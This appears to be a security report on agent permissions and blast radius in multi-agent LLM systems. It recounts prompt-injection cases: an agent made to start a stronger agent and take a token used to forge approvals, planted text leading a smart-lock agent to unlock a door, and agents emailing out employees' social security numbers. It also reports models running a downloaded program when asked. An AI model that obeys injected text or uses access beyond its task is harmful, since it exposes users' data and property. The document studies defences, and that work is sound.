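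The sorting agent posted through an ordinary user account that Google's team had made a collaborator on the repository, so GitHub treated its comments as coming from a trusted person. Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, reproduced this setup in a test project and submitted a proposal containing a note about the review process. The sorting agent followed the note and posted a comment that started the second agent.

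The sorting agent's excess permission came from the account behind its comment tool, which let the tool start a more powerful agent. A review of the sorting agent's tool list would have found very little wrong, because the comment tool looked harmless. Through the more powerful agent, Lisichkin could run commands and take a token that let him edit other people's comments and approve changes as GitHub's automation account.

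Google fixed the underlying problems after Lisichkin reported them in June 2026, but paid no reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge any malicious code. Shortly after his first discovery, the team had added two more agents to the repository, and he found that one could start the other in the same way. This time, the environment of the agent being started contained the bot account's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key. He could not tell from outside how much access either credential gave.

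Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The configuration was real, but the attack he describes in detail took place in his own copy, and he does not report that criminals used it.

### Agents shared by many staff

An agent that serves many employees can show some of them data they aren't permitted to see, even with no attacker involved. The Hacker News article gives the example of a marketing company with about 1,000 employees that deploys an agent to analyze customer behavior. The agent has broad access to the customer database so that it can serve people in different roles. When a new employee with restricted permissions asks why customers are leaving, the agent replies with sensitive details about particular customers that he could not have accessed himself.

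As in the invoice example, the database checks only the agent's permissions. The company had given the agent access that some of its users lacked, and nothing checked which user was asking. Wing Security, which offers the case as an illustration and sells a product for finding such gaps, is too generous in insisting that nothing was misconfigured.

An orchestrator makes the problem of excess permissions worse because it often serves every employee. If it answers the finance director's questions with its own token, that token must give access to the finance director's data. Any other employee can then get the same data by asking, unless a check outside the model blocks the request.

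Running the agent with the user's permissions solves the new employee's case, but it is also how ServiceNow's agents came to act as an administrator. A safer rule is to let the agent perform only actions that the user is allowed to perform and that the agent's task requires. The new employee's restrictions would then apply to the marketing agent's answer. An agent handling the ServiceNow administrator's request would have only the rights needed to sort a ticket, provided the same limit applied to any agent recruited later for the task.

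In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data-security company Immuta, similarly argues that an agent should not automatically receive all of its user's access. He reasons that the agent may find ways to complete a task that nobody foresaw when granting the permissions.

### Mandatory access control between agents

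*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that checks how information reached an agent before the agent uses a tool. The paper defines privilege escalation as any action outside T(q), the smallest set of actions that fulfills the user's request q. Actions include messages between agents as well as tool calls.

Ji and colleagues' main multi-agent example is a household system. A user installs a third-party search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask, before every search, for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent cannot operate the lock, but it sends the request to all the other agents, and the smart-lock agent carries it out. They also got a benign search agent to send the request by planting text in the material it retrieved.

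In practice, nobody knows T(q) before the agent starts work. The defense, SEAgent, therefore applies fixed rules about the flow of information. This is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what each component may do and the components cannot override it. It works in four steps:

1. The operator labels every agent, tool and database. The labels record whether a source is trusted and how sensitive a tool is, among other things.
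2. During a request, SEAgent records each message and tool result as a link in a graph.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with the rules. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a tool of moderate or high sensitivity, however many other agents stand between them.
4. The matching rule allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

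In the household example, SEAgent blocks the unlocking because the path begins with an untrusted search agent, so it does not need to detect malicious wording in the request.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two benchmarks of attacks against single agents. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time without protection, 0.8% with an earlier defense called IsolateGPT, and never with SEAgent. In the worst category of the other benchmark, poisoned reference documents led an unprotected agent to take physically harmful actions in 80% of cases. SEAgent reduced this to zero.

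There is much less evidence for multi-agent systems. The researchers found no large benchmark for attacks between agents and tested the defense against them only in a case study. They also ran SEAgent on a multi-agent benchmark of travel and mortgage tasks, but without labels or rules, because the benchmark simulated its tools. That test measured speed and task completion, and it provides no evidence that the rules would stop attacks through an orchestrator or allow legitimate work.

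SEAgent also depends on correct labels. In a test with harmless tasks, it wrongly blocked two cases in which an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that an operator could label Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so the label would also let an attacker's text through. An orchestrator that reads from many sources and takes many kinds of action would face this problem often.

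In one test with SEAgent's memory component, correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%, although the average over all tasks fell by less than five points.

### Whether a central orchestrator is easier to audit

A company might defend a powerful orchestrator as easier to audit. If 20 agents act separately, an investigator has to collect and match 20 logs, whereas a single log can link a user's request to the workers that handled it and the actions they took if every task passes through one orchestrator.

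This argument holds if the surrounding software, rather than the orchestrator's model, writes the log and enforces the permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authorization at every privileged action, because another agent's output doesn't prove that anyone approved the action. In the invoice example, the database would check the sales manager's rights and the invoice worker's task before returning any rows, regardless of what the orchestrator had told the worker.

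The orchestrator must also have no standing administrator token, meaning one that stays valid between tasks, because it could use that token to access the database directly and bypass both the worker and the check. If a task requires administrator rights, the system can grant them for that task after a person approves it, and revoke them afterwards.

Without these controls, a central design mainly gives an attacker a better target. When the orchestrator does everything through one administrator account, its actions are as hard to trace as those of agents that share a service account. Scott points out in the Help Net Security interview that when a log names only a service account, investigators can't tell from it who authorized the access or why.

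In some OAuth systems, each handoff adds the acting party to a list inside the token, so an investigator can trace the chain of delegation back to the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) emphasizes that recording this chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. Even when every handoff is recorded, the last worker may still have permission to delete everything.

Even a complete log helps only if someone reads it in time. In Unit 42's demonstration, the log showed the share purchase after the financial assistant had made it. A reviewer who looks only at the system's answers may miss an attack. In one *MADBench* example, the agents returned the correct answer in two runs while writing data without authorization.

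The log also has to be protected from the orchestrator. Lisichkin used the token he took in his test project to edit a colleague's comment so that the colleague appeared to have requested an automated review. He then posted an approval as the automation account. The discussion now showed a request, a review and an approval, none of which had really happened. An administrator token for a whole company might allow similar changes to the audit log, so the log should be in a separate system where the orchestrator can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

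## What an attacker reaches from one compromised component

The sorting agent in Google's repository could do little more than read, label and comment, but Lisichkin used a copy of it to start an agent that ran commands. The sorting agent's own permissions were a poor guide to the damage it could do. To estimate that damage in advance, a company can draw its system as a graph of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges), then follow the arrows from any component an attacker might take over.

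### Direct authority and blast radius on a graph

The nodes are agents, credentials and resources. An edge runs from one node to another if control of the first gives an attacker some use of the second. Four kinds of edge cover most of the attacks described so far:

| Edge | Where it runs | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | From an agent to its credentials, and from a credential to the permissions it carries | The token on Smithery's build machine |
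| Can read | From an agent to a file, memory or credential store, and on to any credentials inside | The file in which PocketOS's coding agent found a token |
| Can call | From an agent to another agent or program that acts on its requests | AgentCore's code interpreters, which have their own roles |
| Can steer by its output | From an agent to another agent that reads what it writes | The file-reading agent that passed a fake error message to its orchestrator |

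Each resource node in the graph stands for one action on one kind of resource, such as `customers:read`, so reading customer records and changing them count as two permissions.

A component's direct authority is the set of permissions it reaches through "holds" edges alone. Its blast radius is the set it reaches through any chain of edges. For a component x, this is B(x) = {r : x ⇝ r}, where r is a permission and x ⇝ r means that a path leads from x to r. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agent systems, reports a similar definition from earlier work: all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph.

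Karp (2026), in a mailing-list discussion, uses "permission" for what a program is allowed to do and "authority" for the effects it can cause. A program may have permission only to call a service, but if the service updates a database in response, the program has the authority to make that update. Karp would call direct authority "permission" and the blast radius "authority". *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms, with separate bounds for current and eventual authority. The blast radius is closer to eventual authority, since an attacker may need several steps to reach it.

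The search for a blast radius is simple enough to do by hand on a small system:

1. Start a list with the compromised component.
2. Pick any unexamined node on the list and find every edge that leaves it.
3. Add the node at the end of each edge, unless it is already on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has no unexamined nodes.
5. Count the permissions on the list.

The search assumes that an attacker succeeds wherever an edge exists. In a typical diagram of a multi-agent system, the arrows run from the orchestrator to its workers and represent "can call" edges. The search also needs to include the "can steer" edges, which run from the workers back to the orchestrator, because without them every worker will look harmless.

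Finding the edges takes more work than following them. Cloud policies and tool lists contain most of the "holds" edges, but no policy file lists how one agent's text can influence another. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a tool that derives some of these links from an agent program's source code. One of its queries looks for outside text that can enter an agent's context, a sensitive tool that the agent can trigger, and a route from the text to the tool's arguments, including routes through several agents. SEAgent, the defense from Ji and colleagues, clears its graph after each round, so the graph shows only the links that one request used, whereas a blast radius includes every link that an attacker could use.

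### A worked example

The following company is invented. It handles customer service with five agents, and its systems have ten permissions in total.

| Agent | Permissions its job needs |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | `tickets:read`, `tickets:write`, `mail:send` |
| Mail reader | `inbox:read`, `tickets:write` |
| Records agent | `customers:read` |
| Refunds agent | `refunds:create` |
| Web agent | `web:fetch` |

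No agent needs the remaining three permissions, which are `customers:write`, `database:admin` and `secrets:read`. The last of these opens the company's credential store.

The five jobs need eight grants in total. If the developers give every agent every permission, 42 of the 50 grants (84%) are excess.

The table compares this design with three others. In all four, the orchestrator can call every worker, and the workers' replies can steer the orchestrator.

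| Design | Grants | Mean direct authority | Mean blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has every permission | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Scoped tools, with a credential store that every agent can read | 13 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Scoped workers, with an administrator orchestrator | 15 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Everything scoped | 8 | 1.6 | 7 |

In the second design, each agent has the tools it needs plus `secrets:read`, and the secrets store holds the credentials for everything else. An attacker who takes over any agent can read those credentials and get all ten permissions. In the third design, the workers have only the permissions they need, but each can steer an orchestrator that has every permission.

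In the fourth design, an attacker who takes over any one agent can reach the same seven permissions. Suppose the attacker plants text on a web page and takes over the web agent, which has `web:fetch`. The agent's reply steers the orchestrator, which adds three permissions. The orchestrator then calls the other workers, which add `inbox:read`, `customers:read` and `refunds:create`. If the agents had no influence on one another, the blast radius would be only 1.6.

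### One leftover permission

The second design does not reduce the blast radius, although it removes 37 of the 42 excess grants and so looks much better when judged by direct authority.

Suppose the company removes 41 of the 42 excess grants and overlooks only the web agent's access to the credential store. Mean direct authority falls to 1.8, but the blast radius is still ten for every agent, because the web agent can open the store and any other agent can get it to do so through the orchestrator.

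A company that measures progress by the number of permissions removed would consider this job 98% done. In the second design, removing `secrets:read` from four of the five agents leaves the blast radius at ten, and removing it from the fifth as well reduces the radius to seven. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search after each change and to start with grants that open a store or control an account, even if they are few.

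### Permissions that combine across agents

Scoping also leaves some dangerous combinations in place. The seven remaining permissions include `customers:read` and `mail:send`, which belong to different agents. Both are necessary, so a review of each agent alone would approve them. But the orchestrator can use both agents. If the web agent's reply steers the orchestrator, it can get customer details from the records agent and have them mailed to the attacker. Together, the agents meet Willison's three conditions for data theft. Removing `mail:send` would not fully solve the problem, because the web agent can also send data out in the URL of a page it requests.

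*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of tool calls that an agent is allowed to make individually, but whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorize. Checking the calls one at a time gives no reason to block any of them.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, a notification agent could send email, and a database agent could open a private table of employees' social security numbers only if the user was entitled to see it. An attacker without that right planted text in a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The access check passed because that user had permission. The database agent then fetched the numbers, the orchestrator passed them on, and the notification agent emailed them to the attacker.

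Four of the five models in the test, all from 2025, leaked the numbers at least once. GPT-4.1-mini did so about once in every four to nine queries, depending on the size of the database and on whether the attacker knew its structure. Claude Sonnet 4 never mailed the numbers out, but in a version without the notification agent it sometimes copied them into the public table, where the attacker could read them. A strong orchestrator did little to protect weak workers. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed workers running on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded once in every six to 16 queries, because the database agent paraphrased the planted text and the orchestrator no longer recognized it as suspicious. *MAS-Guard* (2026) had to reconstruct the test because the version of the paper then available included neither code nor data.

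Permissions can also combine over time within one agent. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that could read its own conversation history and send Slack messages. Text from a GitHub issue the agent had retrieved earlier came back into its context through the stored history. Neither permission meant the user had agreed to send information to a recipient chosen by that text.

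*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such combinations arise among skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend a coding agent. The study examined 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files together with sending data over the network. Of these, 651 skills contained no forbidden combination on their own, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills did.

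That percentage greatly overstates the real danger. The researchers inferred each skill's abilities from patterns in its text and code. When a person reviewed 200 of the matches, only about 18%, after weighting, were genuine risks. An operator who works from an exact list of grants should get fewer false alarms, but the result shows that a path in a graph is not necessarily a working attack.

Whether an agent tries to use the access its skills provide also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues asked models directly to download and run a program, an action that one group of skill pairs made possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began to do so in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often with no skills installed.

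### Workers that return only fixed values

The fourth design has a blast radius of seven because the workers reply in free text, which can contain instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) removes that possibility by having a quarantined agent read the untrusted text and return only numbers, true-or-false answers, or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. A separate agent with the powerful tools acts on these values and never sees the text.

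In the invented company, the mail reader might return "complaint", "refund request" or "other", along with a ticket number. The records agent could put a customer's address in what Jacob and colleagues call an opaque variable, which the orchestrator can insert into a letter without reading it. This removes the steering edges created by the workers' replies, but one other path remains:

| Arrangement | Orchestrator | Mail reader | Each other worker | Mean blast radius |
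|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text replies | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed replies, free text in tickets | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Fixed replies, fixed fields in tickets | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |

The mail reader writes tickets, and the orchestrator reads them. If a ticket can contain free text, an attacker's email can steer the orchestrator even though the mail reader's reply is a single word. The company has to restrict the tickets too, or at least keep their text away from the orchestrator's model.

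*Airlock* (2026) describes the same problem with shared workspaces, where agents in different branches of a system read each other's files. In its smart-home test, a bad schedule entry got into an assistant's memory and affected the lamps that the assistant controlled. Another agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team protected the lamps but shut down the assistant. Blocking commands to every device also stopped the unaffected agent. An operator who knows which components read the schedule can contain the fault while stopping less of the system.

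Jacob and colleagues tested their design on three kinds of agent. Each cell gives the figure without the restriction, then with it.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

Each attack used a fixed text, but cleverer wording should not help an attacker much, because none of the attacker's text gets through. The effect on performance depends on the task. The shopping agent needed only two scores for each product review. The bug-fixing agent had to work from a bug category and a list of suspect lines instead of the original report, and it fixed about a third fewer bugs.

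False values still get through, as the forged records did with Claude Code and Codex. If an attacker's email leads the mail reader to return "refund request" and the orchestrator issues a refund on that basis alone, the restriction does not help, so the figure of 2.4 is somewhat optimistic. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes stricter checks on what passes between agents, likewise concedes that a trusted source can supply false information in the correct format. It adds that an attacker may leak data through permitted text, resource names or the timing of actions.

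### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, published in July, argues that companies should limit what agents can do in combination as well as what each may do alone. He uses some of the same terms differently. His "effective autonomy", which is an agent's own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, corresponds to the blast radius here. What he calls the blast radius is a distance between two actions:

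d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

The formula treats the company as a tree of divisions, departments and teams, with resources at the ends of the branches. D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both actions' resources, and F ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. In Parisel's example, two sensitive resources in the same finance team are about 0.014 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource are 0.219 apart, and resources in separate top-level divisions are 0.875 apart. The distance between two actions on the same resource is zero.

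One agent can influence another by writing something the other reads, as the mail reader does with tickets. Parisel also links any two agents that can exchange messages, and treats this influence as two-way because a reply can carry instructions. He keeps a link only if the distance between the agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold the company sets.

A system must meet three conditions: no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has approved every link, and no agents can combine in certain harmful ways. In one such combination, "decision manipulation", an agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to grant the first one access.

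Parisel evaluates his method only on an invented company with ten agents, which he designed to produce six cases. In the decision manipulation case, both agents are well within the individual limit, and only the check for harmful combinations catches them. The example shows that his definitions separate the cases he designed. He leaves it to future work to measure how many real attack paths the method would find and how many false alarms it would raise.

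The threshold can also exclude a real path. In the same example, the deciding agent writes to a queue that the requesting agent reads, but the method drops this link because the distance is only 0.014. If the invented customer-service company kept its customer records and mail system in one department, the method might drop the links between the agents that use them.

Parisel acknowledges several limits of static analysis, which examines permissions without running the system. It does not model time, so it cannot account for delays in revoking access or for approvals that apply only under certain conditions. A path can appear in the graph even if no single piece of data could travel its full length, because each link may depend on different data. The analysis also leaves out message filters and authentication between agents, which might stop an attack.

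Other attacks become visible only in a running system. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on multi-agent systems, finds that in attacks like the one by Triedman and colleagues, an investigator can identify the violation only by tracing where the planted text came from and what authority each agent had through the whole run. A graph also omits any link its author doesn't know about. Before GitGuardian's test, Smithery would have had no reason to include a link from a customer's settings file to its own hosting token.

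### Harm and likelihood

A count gives `web:fetch` and `database:admin` equal weight. By that measure, scoping everything in the invented company reduces the blast radius by only 30%, from ten to seven, which understates the benefit of scoping.

Suppose the company scores each permission for the harm it could do: 1 each for `web:fetch` and `tickets:read`, 2 for `tickets:write`, 3 each for `inbox:read` and `mail:send`, 5 each for `customers:read` and `refunds:create`, 8 for `customers:write`, and 10 each for `secrets:read` and `database:admin`. The total is 48, and the seven permissions that remain after scoping add up to 20. On these invented scores, scoping removes 58% of the potential harm. But the sum doesn't account for combinations. `customers:read` and `mail:send` add up to 8 points, but an attacker with both can steal customer records by emailing them out, which neither permission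 allows alone.

*Bounded Agents* includes harm in its definition of the blast radius. Each resource gets a harm weight between 0 and 1, and each agent gets a budget that its actions use up. An agent can reach only resources that are within its scope and weigh no more than its remaining budget. The paper proves that this set never grows as a task passes from one agent to the next. However, the definition counts only what a worker can do with its own scope and budget. If the worker's reply persuades the orchestrator to act, the damage is limited by the orchestrator's larger scope and budget instead.

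The links between components also differ in how often an attack along them succeeds. A stolen key works reliably, but one agent's attempt to persuade another often fails. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assigns one probability to technical links, such as shared credentials, and another to persuasion between agents.

In the fully scoped design with free-text replies, an attacker who controls the web agent has one permission and gets six more if the agent's reply steers the orchestrator. If that happens with probability p, and the later steps always work, the expected blast radius is 1 + 6p permissions. At p = 0.1 this is 1.6, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once, which raises it to 6.3. *OMNI-LEAK* gives a similar example, in which an attack that works once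 in 500 queries could leak data from a company of 100 people within five days.

The means in the tables also give every agent equal weight, although some are much easier to compromise. The mail reader and the web agent read text from strangers, while the refunds agent receives only the orchestrator's tasks. When replies are fixed but tickets contain free text, the mean blast radius is 3.4, but anyone who can email the company may reach seven permissions through the mail reader.

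## Limiting each agent's tools and data

In the invented customer-service company, the mail reader and the web agent take in text from strangers. The company can't prevent every prompt injection, but it can decide beforehand what each agent is able to do when one succeeds. Surapani and colleagues sort such limits into levels: the tools an agent has, whether it may call one at a given moment, the arguments it may pass, the data it may receive and the authority it may delegate. The first four concern the agent's own work. For the company's refunds agent, they might look like this:

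| Level | Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The agent has only the refund tool | Sending mail or editing customer records |
| Call | It may use the tool only while a refund ticket is open | Refunds during an unrelated job |
| Arguments | At most $100, and only for orders that belong to the customer on the ticket | Large refunds and refunds on other people's orders |
| Data | The tool returns a confirmation number, not the customer's record | Theft of personal details through the tool's reply |

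Giving an agent fewer tools does not address the other three rows. In the GitLost attack, the agent had a good reason to have a reading tool, but the tool caused damage because it accepted the name of a private repository as an argument.

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's reach can also grow after approval without any new code, for example when a tool server rewrites its descriptions or an operator adds email to an agent approved for reading a calendar. They recommend requiring new approval for each such change.

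Few developers seem to combine these limits. In an interview study, *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine of 35 participants controlled both the data their agents could access and the tools they could call.

### One rule for the refund tool

Suppose the refund tool takes an order number and an amount. The rule for arguments is:

allow refund(order, amount) if amount ≤ 100 and owner(order) = customer(ticket)

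The refunds agent is working on a ticket from customer 88. Three calls it might propose would fare as follows:

| Order | Order's owner | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7001 | Customer 88 | $60 | Runs |
| 7001 | Customer 88 | $400 | Refused, because the amount is too high |
| 9314 | Customer 12 | $60 | Refused, because the order belongs to someone else |

The rule works only if its facts come from a reliable source. If the agent supplies the customer number, injected text can make it supply 12 instead of 88, so the order database should provide the order's owner. An attacker's email may also have misled the mail reader, which writes the tickets, so the ticket system should fill in the ticket's customer field from a verified login or address.

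The rule would still let an agent refund $60 on order 7001 five times, since each call would pass. The company also needs to limit the total refunded on an order to what the customer paid. Checking that total requires a record of earlier refunds, so the refund service is a natural place to enforce the limit.

### Checking a call outside the model

An operator could put the same rule in the agent's prompt: never refund more than $100. The model would then weigh that sentence against everything else it reads, including an email that claims a manager has approved an exception. A policy engine, a separate program that holds the rules, works differently:

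1. The model proposes a call by writing the tool's name and arguments.
2. Before anything runs, the surrounding program passes the proposal to the policy engine.
3. The engine finds the rules for that tool and fills in the actual values.
4. If the rules allow the call, it runs. Otherwise the program refuses it, usually with a reason that the model can read.

The attacker's email can still change what the model proposes, but the engine never reads the email. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output only as an input to the authorization decision.

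Such a check can be added with a small hook. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds one to Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, without changing Pi's internals. Pi notifies the added code before each tool call runs, and that code can block the call and send the model the reason.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three common software packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked each call again with its actual arguments. The paper proposes a gate that refuses any call it can't confirm is authorized.

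Some tools are hard to write rules for. A refund call has two arguments with clear meanings, but a shell command is a single string that might do almost anything. The check in *Authority Is Not a String* has to recognize programs such as `grep` and `ls` inside the command to classify them as read-only. Replacing a shell with a few narrow tools makes the rules shorter and more reliable.

A check before the call also can't inspect data that the tool hasn't fetched yet, so limits on data need to be in the tool or the database behind it. For example, the tool could query a view of the customer table that leaves out card numbers.

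### Progent: a model writes the rules

An assistant that takes any request would need a different policy for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write these policies. Each policy is a list of rules, and each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The engine applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. The conditions refer only to the current call, so a rule can cap a refund at $100 but can't count earlier refunds toward that limit.

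The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. Later information can require changes. In the main example in the paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting there.
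3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the injection fools the policy model too, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

Progent checks each proposed policy change with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If the new policy allows no tool calls that the current one forbids, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

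The solver can't distinguish good expansions from bad ones. Steps 2 and 4 both add tools because of text in an email, and whoever approves them has to recognize that the user wanted only the tools added in step 2.

### How Progent performed

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the same injection-attack benchmark that Ji and colleagues used for SEAgent. AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, Slack, travel and office work. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran both the agent and the policies. The operator's fixed rules allowed harmless tools for reading data and forbade nothing.

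| Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 0% |

Refusing every expansion automatically gave slightly better security than approving them all. But the first policy had already provided 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points of improvement between no defense and automatic approval. The solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the 1.0% result, because the system accepted every expansion in that test. The figure for human review is a best case, because the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or add an attacker's address to a list of permitted ones.

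On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without protection and 3.9% with Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Rules the researchers wrote by hand reduced the rate to zero. Defenses that relied on wording, such as repeating the user's task after each tool result or telling the model to ignore other commands, did little to stop attacks on ASB.

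Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, an earlier defense that removed whole tools before the task began, without checking tool arguments, blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through. That comparison is some of the best evidence for writing rules about arguments.

Progent made less difference with newer models because fewer attacks succeeded without it. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defense and 0.5% with Progent. The researchers also tried attacks aimed at the policy model itself, such as text instructing it to allow all tools. These raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

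Progent adds one model call to write the first policy and at least one more after each tool call, to decide whether the policy might need a change. The model makes that decision without seeing the tool's result, so hostile text in it can't influence the decision. If a change seems necessary, another model call drafts it, this time with the result included. Shi and colleagues give no timings. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates were expansions that would have needed a person's approval, but this doesn't show how often a user would be asked for approval in a working day.

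*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its own rules. The solver prevents this only where an approver refuses the bad expansions.

The researchers also tested Progent on a multi-agent system with a coordinator and six specialists, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. They applied one policy to the whole system because all the agents served the same user. Progent can also give each agent its own policy, but this experiment didn't test that.

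### MiniScope: choosing among existing permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) groups tool calls into a hierarchy based on the OAuth scopes that services already define, then finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the user's task. The aim is to enforce strict limits while asking the user to confirm less often. For example, a scope for full access to a mailbox contains the scope for reading it, so a task that only reads mail should get the read scope.

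Containment often doesn't settle the choice. Suppose an agent needs Bob's address and could find it either in the user's contacts or in an old calendar invitation. Permission to read contacts and permission to read the calendar would each be enough, and neither contains the other. MiniScope assigns costs to permissions and solves an integer program, an optimization in which each permission is either in the set or out of it. In outline, the problem is:

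minimize Σ cᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 0 or 1 and the chosen permissions cover every call the task needs

Here cᵢ is the cost of permission i. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If reading contacts and reading the calendar have the same cost, the program provides no security basis for choosing between them. More than one set of permissions can then satisfy "least privilege", and which data the agent can see depends on the costs assigned.

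### PAuth: permission for one operation

Even the narrowest OAuth scope may allow an agent to do more than its task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob, so every transfer under that scope looks equally legitimate to the bank.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a permission carry specific values such as the amount and the recipient. But each call then needs its own permission, so the user must again confirm every step. Some values also don't exist when the user makes the request. If she asks an agent to pay a hotel's invoice, the amount comes from a different server halfway through the task. *Beyond OAuth* argues that no refinement of scopes can express this kind of dependency. The refund rule has the same problem, because one system stores the order's owner and another stores the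 ticket's owner.

The paper's alternative, PAuth, derives permissions from the task itself. It uses natural-language "slices" of the user's request and signed envelopes, and it includes software for MCP servers and a benchmark called AuthBench. Nobody has to write a standing policy, because each request determines what the agent may do. The permissions therefore depend heavily on how the request is worded, and "pay the hotel" allows more operations than "pay the hotel's March invoice". An attacker who altered the invoice could presumably still choose the amount, because tying the payment to the invoice doesn't establish that the invoice is accurate.

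### Hiding tools until a step needs them

An agent can also receive its tools one step at a time. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents that write a full plan before they read any outside data. In its example, the plan is to calculate a total and then email it. During the calculation the agent has only a calculator, so an injection at that point can't make it send mail. The attacker's text might still end up in the body of the email sent in the second step.

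*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits an agent's tools and their risks before deployment, then exposes only the tools that each step needs while the agent works. The audit matters because a tool's description may not match what the tool does, and a filter that relies on a misleading description will expose the tool at the wrong moment. *AgenTRIM* also treats too few permissions as a fault, because they make tasks fail.

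*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, which sets a stricter condition for revealing a dangerous tool. Each tool has a contract that specifies what must be true before it runs and what becomes true afterwards. The system shows a risky tool only if it lies on the most efficient path to the goal and a trusted step has already confirmed a required fact. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the system has confirmed the recipient. At the invented company, the refund tool would stay hidden until a lookup in the order database had confirmed the owner.

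The path calculation adds a penalty of 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool, multiplied by a weight the operator chooses. With a larger weight, the system will take a longer route to avoid deleting or sending anything.

On Iyer and Babu's own controlled benchmark, gating eliminated injected calls to the high-risk tools that the attacks targeted, and agents still finished tasks that legitimately needed those tools. Seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The result holds only if the server rejects calls to hidden tools, in case the model guesses a name, and outside text can never set a confirmation. The defense failed when the researchers let an injection forge a confirmation.

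### SkillScope: repairing skills before use

Skills can include steps that the user's request doesn't require. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill that logs focused work. When a user asks for last week's chart, its steps also include collecting the computer's network settings and command history and sending them to a Telegram account.

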